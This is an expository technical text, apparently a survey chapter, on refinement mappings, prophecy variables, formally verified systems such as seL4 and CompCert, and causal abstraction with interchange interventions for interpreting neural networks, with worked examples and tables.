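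In their proof, Lynch and Vaandrager place a third system between the implementation and the specification. Its state is the list of visible events so far. There is a forward simulation from the implementation to this system because each visible event extends the list in only one way. There is a backward simulation from this system to the specification because each list has only one possible past. The backward simulation relates each list to the specification states that can be reached by producing exactly those events.

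Infinite behaviours are a problem for backward simulations, as they were for prophecy variables. Suppose one machine emits the letter *a* forever, and another starts with any finite number of *a*'s left to emit. Relating every state of the first machine to every state of the second gives a backward simulation. But the second machine cannot emit *a* forever, so the simulation shows only that the finite runs match. The conclusion extends to infinite runs if each implementation state is related to only finitely many specification states. When the specification has finite invisible nondeterminism, the construction with the third system can always meet this condition. Lynch and Vaandrager attribute the asymmetry between forward and backward simulations to the fact that every past is finite but a future may be infinite. Their systems have no supplementary property, so their theorem does not involve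 machine closure or internal continuity.

### Predicting the next action

In *Prophecy Made Simple*, Lamport and Merz report that the original prophecy variables were hard to define even in simple examples, and that they never managed to define one for a realistic example. They attribute the difficulty to the need to reason backward from the future.

Their new kind of prophecy variable predicts which of a set of actions will happen next. Its initial value may be any action in the set. An action in the set can happen only if it is the variable's current value, and the variable then takes an arbitrary new value from the set. Actions outside the set leave the variable unchanged. The variable *p* in the sending example has this form, with a separate action for each number the system could send.

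For any behaviour of the original system, we can make the predictions correct by setting the variable at each moment to whichever action in the set happens next, or to any action if none of them ever happens again. This argument does not work backwards from a last state, so there can be infinitely many possible predictions. The sending example needs infinitely many because there are infinitely many whole numbers.

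A prediction may also be impossible to fulfil, and the system may then get stuck. This is harmless because a system with no liveness requirement was already free to stop, and a liveness requirement that forbids stopping there rules out the stuck behaviour. The system with the added variable may no longer be machine closed. Lamport and Merz agree that such a specification is weird, but it is used only in the proof.

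They apply the method to a shared memory in which each writer has its own register. A reader wants a snapshot, meaning the contents of all the registers at a single moment. In a simplified version of a published algorithm, the reader reads the registers one by one, repeatedly, until two successive rounds give the same result. The writers number their writes, so the reader can detect a new write even if it repeats the old value. In the specification, taking the snapshot is a single hidden step.

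Suppose there are two registers, both with old values. The reader has read both of them once, and the first one a second time. The first writer now puts a new value in the first register and finishes. What happens next decides when the hidden step took place:

- If the reader reaches the second register before it changes, the two rounds agree and the reader returns two old values. The hidden step must have come before the first writer's change.
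- If the second writer changes its register first, the rounds differ and the reader continues. It may then return two new values, in which case the hidden step must come after both changes.

When the first writer finishes, the mapped state must already show whether the hidden step has happened, but that depends on what happens later. Lamport and Merz therefore split the proof in two. They write an intermediate specification that lists everything the memory has contained since the read began and picks one entry when the read ends. Proving that the algorithm meets this specification requires only a history variable. To prove that the intermediate specification implements the original one, they add a prophecy variable that predicts which entry the reader will return, and a stuttering variable that adds a step to match the hidden one at the right moment.

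They use a prophecy constant, whose value never changes, for predictions about an entire behaviour. In the hidden-countdown example, a constant *n* predicts where the counter will stop, and the mapping sets the hidden number to *n* minus the counter. In the hidden-bit example, a constant predicts whether the counter will ever stop. The proof treats the constant as fixed but arbitrary, so it effectively uses a separate refinement mapping for each value.

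With these tools, Lamport and Merz prove completeness without the three conditions of 1988. For every correct implementation, adding history and stuttering variables and either prophecy variables or prophecy constants makes a refinement mapping possible, provided that the language for writing them is expressive enough. They prove this by predicting the entire behaviour, but advise against doing so in practice, because the result would be an argument about whole behaviours written as if it were about states.

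### Existence and correctness

Neither completeness theorem shows how to find a useful mapping. Abadi and Lamport also leave open which languages can express the variables and mappings that their theorem guarantees. If someone fails to find a mapping, the implementation may be wrong, or the proof may need another variable.

A refinement mapping proves that an implementation is correct, even if the mapping relies on added variables. It shows that the implementation with those variables meets the specification, and the rules for adding variables ensure that the original has the same visible behaviour. By the completeness theorem, the converse also holds under Abadi and Lamport's three conditions, so an implementation is correct exactly when one can add history and prophecy variables that make a refinement mapping exist.

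## What completed refinement proofs have guaranteed

By 2009, researchers had finished refinement proofs for an operating system kernel and a compiler, and others have since searched verified software for bugs. Their work gives evidence about how much effort a refinement proof takes for software that people use and how far people can rely on the result, which the completeness theorems don't cover.

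### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel is the part that runs with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every program on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the seL4 kernel, a small kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, implements an abstract specification. They wrote the proof in Isabelle, a program that helps people construct proofs and checks every step.

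The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. They differ, for example, in how they describe the scheduler, which decides which thread (a running sequence of instructions) gets the processor next.

| Description | Scheduler | Lines in Isabelle |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | Picks any runnable thread, or an idle thread | 4,900 |
| Executable specification | Searches queues of threads, highest priority first | 13,000 |
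| C code | Implements the queues with pointers and arrays | 15,000 |

Klein and colleagues used forward simulation to prove that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one. Refinement is transitive, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. In their model, programs running on the kernel can make any change to the memory they have access to, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. The theorem implies that the kernel never crashes, that it finishes every system call (a request from a program), and that no malformed request can subvert it.

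The proof is 200,000 lines long, about 23 lines for each line of C. It took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into work specific to seL4 and the rest into tools and libraries. Designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years. Most of the proof effort went into the more than 150 invariants. In the first refinement step, they took 80% of the effort, and matching the steps of the two specifications took the rest. Invariants take so much work because every part of the kernel has to preserve them, including parts unrelated to the data they describe.

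Before the verification of the C code began in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another processor had found 16 defects in it. The verification found 144 more. These were mainly typos, misreadings of the specification and places that programmers had forgotten to update, but many could crash the kernel or create a security hole. The first refinement step had already exposed flawed algorithms and led to about 500 changes to the two specifications. About half of these changes fixed bugs.

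The theorem assumes that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware are correct, and it leaves out 1,200 lines of start-up code. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic might say they have only shown that the kernel has the same bugs as its specification. They reply that the specification is easier to reason about because it uses simpler concepts and is a third as long as the C code when both are in the same notation. Murray and Sewell, in *Above and beyond*, add compiler bugs to the cynic's objection. A later proof deals with those bugs by showing that the kernel's binary code correctly implements the C code, as Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*.

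### The CompCert compiler

A compiler translates programs into instructions for a processor, and a bug in it can produce code that lacks the properties someone has proved about the original program. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) describes CompCert, which translates a large subset of C into PowerPC assembly code. The specification is whatever program the user wants to compile, so the proof has to cover all such programs.

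Leroy proves that CompCert preserves semantics, meaning that if no behaviour of the source program goes wrong, then every behaviour of the compiled code is also a behaviour of the source program. A behaviour consists of the program's inputs and outputs, and whether it stops, runs forever or goes wrong, for instance by reading past the end of an array. Leroy does not require the two programs to have the same behaviours, because C often lets the compiler choose the order in which to evaluate parts of an expression, and a compiler may delete a division by zero whose result the program never uses.

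CompCert's correctness theorem doesn't cover source programs that can have undefined behavior. It also allows the compiler to report an error and produce no code. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it, so only testing can show that CompCert is useful.

CompCert works in 14 passes, and Leroy proves each pass correct separately, usually by simulation. One pass assigns the program's temporary values to the processor's few registers. Two values can share a register if the program never needs both at once. The relation between the states of the pass's input and output programs therefore requires a value to be in its register only if the program may still use it.

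The code that assigns values to registers is unverified, but a small verified checker examines each assignment and stops the compilation if two values that are needed at the same time share a register. Leroy took this approach because checking an assignment is easier than proving that the method for finding it always works.

The development took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, 76% of which are the correctness proof. On a small set of test programs, the compiled code ran on average 12% slower than code from the widely used GCC compiler at its second optimization level. Users still have to trust the formal definitions of C and PowerPC assembly, the unverified parser, assembler and linker, the tools that turn the Coq code into a working compiler, and Coq itself.

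In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers with random C programs generated by their tool, Csmith. Each program has only one correct result, so they compiled it with several compilers and compared the results. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point.

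In CompCert, six of these wrong-code bugs were in the unverified front end. One made the compiled program treat −1 as greater than 1, because it compared the two as unsigned numbers. Two other bugs came from the formal definition of PowerPC assembly, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The assembler rejected the resulting code.

Yang and colleagues found bugs in the optimization passes of all the other compilers but none in CompCert's. CompCert's main developer then extended the verified part of the compiler, partly in response to their reports. By early 2011, after about six CPU-years of testing, CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors.

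### Bugs in verified distributed systems

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each uses a protocol to keep copies of data consistent across several computers. Of the 16 bugs they found, 11 were in the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk, 3 were in the verification tools, and 2 were in specifications.

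Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, although such protocols are notoriously hard to implement. A year of bug reports for four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. Those systems are larger and have far more users, so the researchers warn against comparing the numbers directly. They suggest that verified code is more reliable because a mistake in it can survive only if the specification or the tools contain a matching mistake.

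The connecting code mostly failed because it didn't behave as the verified code required. Verdi's server, for example, crashed if a request arrived in pieces, because it was written to get the whole request from a single network read. Another Verdi bug was in code generated from a verified function. The function called itself once for each request that another server had missed, and ran out of memory when there were more than 500,000. The proof did not cover how much memory these calls would need.

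A more alarming bug could make IronFleet's build tool report that a program had passed when the prover had crashed, even if the program asserted something false. The prover did crash, because IronFleet came with incompatible libraries.

IronFleet's specification also didn't require the server to carry out each request exactly once. This matters because clients resend a request if they think the first copy got lost. The server did detect duplicates, but the program still passed verification after Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines. IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include this requirement.

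### Secrecy and refinement

Even with a good specification and perfect tools, refinement does not preserve every property. If every run the specification allows has a property, then every run of the implementation has it too, since the specification allows all of them. Secrecy may not carry over, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on which outputs were possible in other runs.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, describe a system that holds a secret bit *h* and is allowed by its specification to output 0, 1 or *h*. Someone who sees the output 1 learns nothing for certain, because 1 is possible whatever *h* is. The specification also allows every run of an implementation that always outputs *h*, and a mapping that leaves every state unchanged proves that this implementation is a refinement. But anyone who sees its output learns *h*, because the implementation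 has dropped the runs that kept *h* hidden.

Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on a system's whole set of runs a hyperproperty. Refinement preserves a hyperproperty if removing runs from the set can never make it false. Some secrecy policies meet this condition, such as the policy that any two runs that start out looking the same to a public user must continue to look the same. Removing runs cannot create a pair that violates this policy. Generalized noninterference, however, requires that for any two runs there is a third with the secret inputs of the first and the public events of the second. An implementation can violate it by leaving out the third run. Performance requirements can fail in the same way, because dropping the fastest runs raises the mean response time over all runs.

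The 2009 specification of seL4 lets the scheduler pick any runnable thread, so a scheduler whose choices depended on a secret would satisfy it. The original scheduler leaked information through its choices, according to *Verified information flow security*, a log kept by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. In a 2013 paper also titled *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues added a scheduler that runs isolated groups of programs in a fixed order, each for a fixed amount of time. They proved that information flows between the groups only where the system's configuration permits it.

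The seL4 secrecy proof uses a definition of secrecy that refinement preserves, so the researchers could prove secrecy for the abstract specification and use the existing refinement theorem to extend the result to 8,830 lines of C. They estimate that this reduced the effort about tenfold. The proof assumes that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and start-up code are correct, and it restricts how users may configure the kernel. It does not cover timing leaks, which can occur when a program overruns its group's time slot by making a system call just before the slot ends. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes a defence against timing leaks in which the system clears the processor's internal caches when it switches between programs and pads each switch to take the same amount of time.

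### Proofs written by AI systems

Changing verified software also means repairing its proof. Klein and colleagues took a day to design and write a system call that combined several existing ones, and less than a week to update the proof. But when they added a new kind of single-use permission, verifying the kernel again took about a person-year, even though less than 5% of the code had changed, because the addition broke invariants that much of the kernel relied on.

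The software consultancy Tweag (2026) calls this maintenance one of the biggest burdens of formal proof. A small change to a data type can affect many proofs, and Tweag finds AI agents especially helpful for making edits in many places at once.

AI systems can also prove many of the theorems in existing verification projects. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) combines language models trained on individual proof steps with Isabelle's automatic tools. The system proves up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark based on seL4. Benchmarks like this provide the statements to prove, but in a new project someone also has to find the invariants.

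In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software and its proofs in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada with a tool that checks code against stated conditions. The software includes cryptography and TLS 1.3, a protocol that protects web traffic. A blog post of the same name (2026) reports 77,700 lines of code and 49,280 proved conditions. Supervising the agents cost 20 to 40 times less than verifying the code by hand would have, but the proofs missed several critical defects.

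Reading the specification carefully matters more when proofs take little effort to produce. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, a guide for users of the proof-checking language F*, warns that agents can produce far more than people can review. The checker can confirm that the code matches its specification, but people still have to make sure that the specification is what they intended.

### The form of the guarantee

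Each of these proofs establishes a stated property for all runs of a system if its assumptions hold. Leroy's theorem covers every program that CompCert accepts, while six CPU-years of testing can try only finitely many. The stated property may be weaker than users expect, as it was for IronFleet, and an assumption may be false, as it was for Verdi.

Because a proof makes many of its assumptions explicit, people can test them separately. Fonseca and colleagues built tools that test the specifications, the verifiers and the connecting code, but not the verified code itself. The tools detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The three they miss include one in which Verdi ran out of memory, which came from an assumption the proof left implicit.

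## Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

The definition of causal abstraction grew out of work by Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), who asked in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* when two causal models with different amounts of detail can describe the same system. They give an example from medicine, where researchers once mistakenly treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease. When researchers tested this by putting patients on different diets, some experiments found that more cholesterol led to more heart disease, and others found the opposite. The total combines LDL cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, and HDL cholesterol, which protects against it. A diet that raises LDL and one that raises HDL can therefore change the total by the same amount but have opposite effects on the heart.

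### Two maps and an equation

A setting of a causal model gives a value to every variable. In a model without loops or randomness, each intervention *i* leads to exactly one setting. Solve(*L*, *i*) denotes this setting for the low-level model *L*, and Solve(*H*, *j*) denotes the setting of the high-level model *H* under an intervention *j*. Giving a network an input is also an intervention, since it fixes the input variables.

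The definition uses two maps. The state map τ turns settings of *L* into settings of *H*, and the intervention map ω turns interventions on *L* into interventions on *H*. In the version of Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, *H* is an exact transformation of *L* under τ and ω if

τ(Solve(*L*, *i*)) = Solve(*H*, ω(*i*))

for every intervention *i* for which ω is defined. This is the commuting diagram for interventions in symbols, with the route through *L* on the left and the route through *H* on the right. Rubenstein and colleagues wrote their original definition for models with random noise, so it requires the two sides to have the same probability distribution.

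In the cholesterol example, τ adds LDL and HDL and keeps the level of heart disease. Suppose one diet sets LDL to 150 and HDL to 50, and another sets both to 100. The natural ω maps both diets to "set the total to 200". *H* then gives one level of heart disease, but *L* gives a different level for each diet, so the equation fails for at least one of them, whatever function *H* uses. It could hold if ω covered only one of the diets, so a claim of exact transformation means little unless we know which interventions it covers.

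Rubenstein and colleagues place two conditions on ω. Every high-level intervention under consideration must be the translation of some low-level one, because otherwise *H* would describe actions that nobody can carry out. The map must also preserve order, meaning that if one intervention extends another by fixing more variables, its translation must extend the other's translation.

To see why order matters, suppose τ adds two variables, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and *X*₁ is normally 1. Setting *X*₂ to 0 makes the sum 1, and setting both variables to 0 makes the sum 0. An ω that translates these interventions as "set the sum to 1" and "set the sum to 0" can satisfy the equation. But the second intervention on the variables extends the first by also setting *X*₁ to 0, while the second intervention on the sum has to undo the first.

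Exact transformations compose, as refinements do. Suppose τ₁ and ω₁ lead from a network *L* to an intermediate model *M*, and τ₂ and ω₂ lead from *M* to an algorithm *H*. Using the equation twice gives

τ₂(τ₁(Solve(*L*, *i*))) = τ₂(Solve(*M*, ω₁(*i*))) = Solve(*H*, ω₂(ω₁(*i*))).

This holds for every intervention that both maps can translate. Researchers can therefore simplify a network in stages, much as Klein and colleagues linked seL4's C code to its abstract specification through an executable specification.

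### Deriving one map from the other

In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) argue that the original definition of an exact transformation is too permissive. In their most extreme example, two unrelated models are exact transformations of each other. The only intervention allowed is to do nothing, each model has only one possible input, and τ maps every setting of one model to the single setting that the other reaches.

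Another of their examples shows that a freely chosen ω can hide a causal difference. In terms of lamps, suppose one machine has two lamps, the second of which always copies the first, and another machine has two independent lamps. On the first machine we may switch only the first lamp, and on the second we may only switch both lamps together. Let τ leave every setting unchanged, and let ω translate "switch the first lamp on" as "switch both lamps on". The equation holds in both directions because both machines end up with both lamps on, even though the first lamp controls the second only in the first machine.

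Beckers and Halpern's remedy is to derive ω from τ. A low-level intervention *i* leaves open every setting that agrees with it on the variables it fixes. If τ maps those settings to exactly the settings that some high-level intervention *j* leaves open, then ω(*i*) = *j*. If no *j* fits, ω(*i*) is undefined. In the lamp example, ω must now translate "switch the first lamp on" as itself, and the equation fails because the second lamp responds on only one machine. In the cholesterol example, setting LDL alone to 150 leaves open every total from 150 up. No intervention on the total leaves open exactly that range, so ω is undefined for this intervention.

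They also require τ to reach every high-level setting. Otherwise *H* could contain an extra variable that τ always sets to "on", and *H* could behave in any way when that variable is "off".

### Constructive abstraction

Neural network research mostly uses a more restrictive relation, constructive abstraction, which *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes as perhaps the paradigmatic notion of causal abstraction. It requires τ to work on separate groups of variables. An alignment consists of:

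- a division of the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable, plus a group of ignored variables that may be empty
- for each high-level variable, a function from the values of its group to the values of that variable.

Together these functions make up τ, which determines ω as before. *H* is a constructive abstraction of *L* under the alignment if it is an exact transformation of *L* under τ and ω.

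The groups must not overlap, which excludes some reasonable descriptions. Beckers and Halpern consider an object with a velocity *v*, a height *h* and a mass *m*, and describe it by its kinetic energy ½*mv*² and its potential energy 9.81*mh*. Both energies depend on the mass, so no division into groups produces them. The derived ω also translates fixing the mass as doing nothing, because a suitable velocity and height can still produce any pair of energies, even though changing the mass does change the energies. The description works if we allow only interventions that set all three quantities at once. In trained networks, a single activation often contributes to several high-level variables, as the mass does here, in which case researchers learn a change of coordinates before they form the groups.

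The network that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built by hand for the pairs puzzle with shapes does not require such a step. They call the puzzle hierarchical equality, and each of its four shapes is a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The algorithm is the circuit for bits with the variables renamed: *Y*₁ is True if the first two shapes are the same, *Y*₂ is True if the last two are, and the output *Z* is True if *Y*₁ = *Y*₂.

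Geiger, in *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, a programming notebook that accompanies the theory, gives the network's weights. Each shape enters as two numbers. The choice of numbers is arbitrary, so let a triangle be (1, 0), a square (0, 1) and a pentagon (1, 1). If the first two shapes are (*a*₁, *a*₂) and (*b*₁, *b*₂), the first four neurons of the first hidden layer contain

ReLU(*a*₁ − *b*₁), ReLU(*a*₂ − *b*₂), ReLU(*b*₁ − *a*₁), ReLU(*b*₂ − *a*₂).

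All four are 0 if the shapes are the same, and at least one is positive if they differ. Neurons 5 to 8 do the same for the last two shapes. Write *D* for the sum of neurons 1 to 4 and *E* for the sum of neurons 5 to 8. The second hidden layer and the output then work as in the network for bits, and give the answer False a score of

|*D* − *E*| − 0.999999(*D* + *E*).

The score for True is always 0.00000000000001, which settles the tie when *D* and *E* are both 0. The network gives the answer with the higher score.

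The alignment assigns neurons 1–4 to *Y*₁, neurons 5–8 to *Y*₂, the two scores to *Z*, and two input numbers to each shape. It leaves out the second hidden layer.

### Dropping variables, merging variables and merging values

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that every alignment consists of three operations applied in order. The first, marginalization, drops the ignored variables and connects their causes directly to their effects. In the shapes network, this removes the second hidden layer and makes the scores depend directly on the first. The second operation merges each group into one variable, so neurons 1 to 4 become a single variable whose value is a list of four numbers. The third merges values. The list 0, 0, 0, 0 becomes True, and every other list that a pair of shapes can produce becomes False.

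Merging values discards differences that have no effect. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues compare this to a philosopher's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, naming crimson as the cause is misleading, since the bird would have pecked at scarlet too.

The operations can also discard a difference that has an effect, and then the result is not an abstraction. For example, merging LDL and HDL into one variable and then merging all values with the same sum gives total cholesterol, even though LDL and HDL have different effects. An alignment is therefore only a hypothesis that one has to test by intervening.

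### One swap on two levels

The usual test is the interchange intervention. We run a model on one input, the base, while fixing some internal variables to the values they take on another input, the source. The values for different variables can also come from different sources. For example, let the base be triangle, triangle, triangle, square, and the source be square, triangle, triangle, triangle. We run the model on the base but fix the value for the first pair to what it is on the source.

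| | Base △△△□ | Source □△△△ | Base after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Y*₁ | True | False | **False** |
| *Y*₂ | False | True | False |
| Algorithm's answer | False | False | True |
| Neurons 1–4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | **0, 1, 1, 0** |
| Neurons 5–8 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Score for False | 0.000002 | 0.000002 | −3.999996 |
| Network's answer | False | False | True |

Bold marks the values copied from the source. In the algorithm, the swap makes both pairs count as different, so the answer becomes True. In the network, *D* and *E* are both 2 after the swap, the score for False drops far below the score for True, and the answer is also True. This test is demanding because the correct answer after the swap differs from the answers to both inputs. A network that ignored the new activations would still answer False, and so would one that switched to its answer for the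 source.

For this network we can prove that every swap works. The score for False equals 0.000001(*D* + *E*) minus twice the smaller of *D* and *E*. After any swap, *D* and *E* each still come from some pair of shapes, and each is positive exactly when the two shapes in its pair differ. If only one of them is positive, the score is positive and the network answers False. If both are positive, each is at least 1 with our choice of numbers, so the score is negative and the network answers True. If both are 0, the score is 0 and the tie goes to True.

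With 81 possible bases and 81 possible sources, the argument covers 6,561 swaps of *Y*₁ alone and the same number of *Y*₂ alone. It also covers 531,441 swaps that replace both variables from separate sources. The argument depends on how the shapes are encoded. If two different shapes had almost identical numbers, *D* could be so small that the network would treat them as the same.

### The map that inputs induce

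Researchers usually choose the groups and decide how to read the inputs and outputs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues then construct the rest of the map from the two models, so nobody has to write a function from neurons 1 to 4 to True and False before running this test. They run the network and the algorithm on the same input and map the activations of each group to the value of the matching variable. The source above produces 0, 1, 1, 0 in neurons 1 to 4 and makes *Y*₁ False, so these activations map to False.

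The resulting map is defined only on activations that some input produces. With three shapes, neurons 1 to 4 can contain seven different lists, one of which maps to True and six to False. The map is undefined for the list 0.5, 0, 0, 0, even though the network would run with it and treat the pair as different. The only interventions on internal variables that ω can translate are therefore the interchange interventions, and the equation does not constrain what the network does when someone sets its neurons to other values.

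A swap can produce activations that the map doesn't cover. If the group for one variable feeds into the group for another, changing the first may give the second values that no input produces. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues normally count the equation as false in that case.

The construction can also fail to give a function. Suppose a researcher wrongly assigns neurons 5 to 8 to *Y*₁. The inputs △△△□ and □△△□ both produce 1, 0, 0, 1 in these neurons, but *Y*₁ is True for the first and False for the second, so the map would have to send the same list to both True and False. The MIT database had a similar problem, because one state of the code corresponded to several collections of numbers. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues conclude that when this happens, the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network under that alignment.

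Swaps can reveal the conflict. With △△△△ as the base, copying neurons 5 to 8 from either △△△□ or □△△□ gives the network the same numbers, so it answers False both times. The algorithm answers True when *Y*₁ comes from △△△□ and False when it comes from □△△□, so one of the two swaps must fail.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of sampled interchange interventions on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. One chooses a probability distribution over bases and sources, samples from it, and performs the same swap on both models. IIA is one of several ways to turn the all-or-nothing equation into a score. If the base and the source are always the same input, a swap changes nothing and IIA equals the network's ordinary accuracy at matching the algorithm.

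IIA compares only outputs, whereas the equation compares all the high-level variables. Some recent work omits the map on internal variables. In *PLOT* (2026), a proposed match between a variable and a network specifies which activations to change and how, but not how to read them as values.

IIA depends on the network, the algorithm and the alignment between them. With the correct alignment, the shapes network has an IIA of 100%. With neurons 5 to 8 wrongly assigned to *Y*₁ and shapes drawn at random, swaps of *Y*₁ succeed 41 times in 81 (about 51%), although the network still solves the puzzle perfectly.

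Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* stresses that a network can have perfect accuracy and still have imperfect IIA. One example from Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues is a case of this, a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. Its hidden layer contains ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁) and *x*₁ + *x*₂, and its output is half their total. They drop the third activation, merge the first two into one variable, and merge that variable's values into a single bit that is 1 if *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂. The resulting algorithm outputs *x*₁ if the bit is 1 and *x*₂ if it is 0. They present it as a constructive abstraction of the network, and the two do agree on every input.

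The algorithm and the network disagree after a swap. Let the base be 1, 2 and the source 2, 1. The source makes the bit 1, so the algorithm outputs the base's first number, 1. In the network, the first two activations become 1 and 0 and the third is still 3, so the output is 2. The network adds the first two activations, which gives the distance between the numbers but not which is larger. A better description of the network is that it takes half the sum and adds half the distance.

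### When every swap succeeds

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, brought constructive abstraction to neural networks. Their introductory example is a network that adds three digits. The hypothesis is that it starts by adding the first two and stores their sum at some location. With the base 1, 2, 3 and the source 4, 5, 6, replacing the base's stored sum with the source's should change the output from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. They proved that if the corresponding swap succeeds for every base and every source, then every intervention on the algorithm's intermediate sum has an equivalent intervention on the network.

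The general proof covers an algorithm with one intermediate variable and assumes that the map induced from inputs is a function. Success on every swap nearly guarantees this. If two inputs produce the same activations, the network gives the same output whichever one is the source, so the algorithm must too. The two inputs' high-level values can then differ only in ways that never affect the algorithm's output.

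Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied the method to natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined words such as "every", "no" and "not", and the high-level model was an algorithm that compares the two sentences phrase by phrase. A network based on the language model BERT got 88% of the hardest test cases right, and an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46%. For each intermediate variable of the algorithm, they searched the networks for a location where swaps had the predicted effect. They found that the BERT network partially follows the algorithm and that the LSTM shows no such structure.

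When an algorithm only partly matches a network, a single average does not show which inputs the algorithm describes well. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) therefore use the results of swaps between pairs of inputs to divide the input space into a region where the interpretation is highly faithful and a region where it is not. They then look for what distinguishes the inputs in the two regions.

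## Matching steps compared with matching interventions

Refinement and causal abstraction both require a diagram to commute. The computation in that diagram is one step that the implementation takes by itself in a refinement proof, but a whole run of the network after an intervention in causal abstraction. The same map can therefore meet one requirement for every input and fail the other almost every time.

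### The two diagrams

| | Refinement mapping | Exact causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| What one translates | States | Settings and interventions |
| What has to match | Initial states and single steps | The outcome of each intervention |
| Relation required | The specification allows the mapped step | The two outcomes are equal |
| States that count | Those the implementation can reach | Also those that only an intervention produces |

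A setting of a causal model usually contains more than a program state does. It includes the inputs, every activation and the output, so a single setting records the whole behaviour of a network that runs once from input to output.

The third row matters when the upper level leaves something open. Suppose a specification requires only that the output be at least as large as both inputs. A program that returns the larger input meets it. For the inputs 1 and 3, the specification allows any output of at least 3, and the program returns 3. One could also write this specification as a causal model, because Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues allow models with loops, which can have several solutions. But their equation requires the two sets of solutions to be equal. The program has one solution for these inputs and the specification has infinitely many, so the equation fails.

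The earlier clock that stores its next hour illustrates the last row. It would take an illegal step from the state *hr* = 7, *nx* = 3, but it never reaches that state, so the proof uses an invariant to exclude it. In an interchange intervention, researchers deliberately create states of this kind by combining activations from different inputs.

### The larger of two numbers

The earlier network that finds the larger of two positive numbers is small enough to test both ways. Call its hidden activations

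*y*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *y*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), *y*₃ = *x*₁ + *x*₂,

so that its output is ½(*y*₁ + *y*₂ + *y*₃). Call the algorithm's bit *B*. It is 1 if *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, in which case the algorithm outputs *x*₁, and otherwise it is 0 and the algorithm outputs *x*₂.

To compare them, we need to read *B* from the hidden layer. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues' formula sets *B* to 1 when *y*₁ ≥ 0. This must be a mistake, because ReLU never outputs a negative number, so *B* would be 1 for every input. The intended reading sets *B* to 1 exactly when *y*₂ = 0.

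Without interventions, the map commutes for all positive inputs. There are two cases:

- If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, then *y*₁ = *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *y*₂ = 0, so we read *B* = 1, as the algorithm requires. The network outputs ½(*x*₁ − *x*₂ + *x*₁ + *x*₂) = *x*₁, and so does the algorithm.
- If *x*₁ < *x*₂, then *y*₁ = 0 and *y*₂ = *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is positive, so we read *B* = 0. The network outputs ½(*x*₂ − *x*₁ + *x*₁ + *x*₂) = *x*₂, and so does the algorithm.

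We can treat the network as a state machine that computes the hidden layer and then the output. The map that keeps the inputs and the output and reads *B* from *y*₂ is then a refinement mapping. It proves that the network returns the larger number for every pair of positive numbers.

Swaps break the match, as an example in the previous section showed. A more extreme case has 1, 3 as the base and 5, 2 as the source, with *y*₁ and *y*₂ copied from the source.

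| | Base 1, 3 | Source 5, 2 | Base after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *y*₁, *y*₂ | 0, 2 | 3, 0 | **3, 0** |
| *y*₃ | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Network's output | 3 | 5 | 3.5 |
| *B* | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| Algorithm's output | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The network's output is not even one of the two inputs, and the network and the algorithm would also disagree for almost any other choice of numbers. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the base's numbers, let *d* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and let *d*′ be the same difference for the source. After the swap, the network outputs ½(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + |*d*′|). The algorithm outputs *x*₁, which is ½(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *d*), if *d*′ ≥ 0, and *x*₂, which is ½(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − *d*), if *d*′ < 0. In both cases the outputs are equal only if *d*′ = *d*, when the swap changes nothing. If we draw the inputs at random from a continuous range, *d* and *d*′ are almost never equal, so the interchange intervention accuracy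 is 0%.

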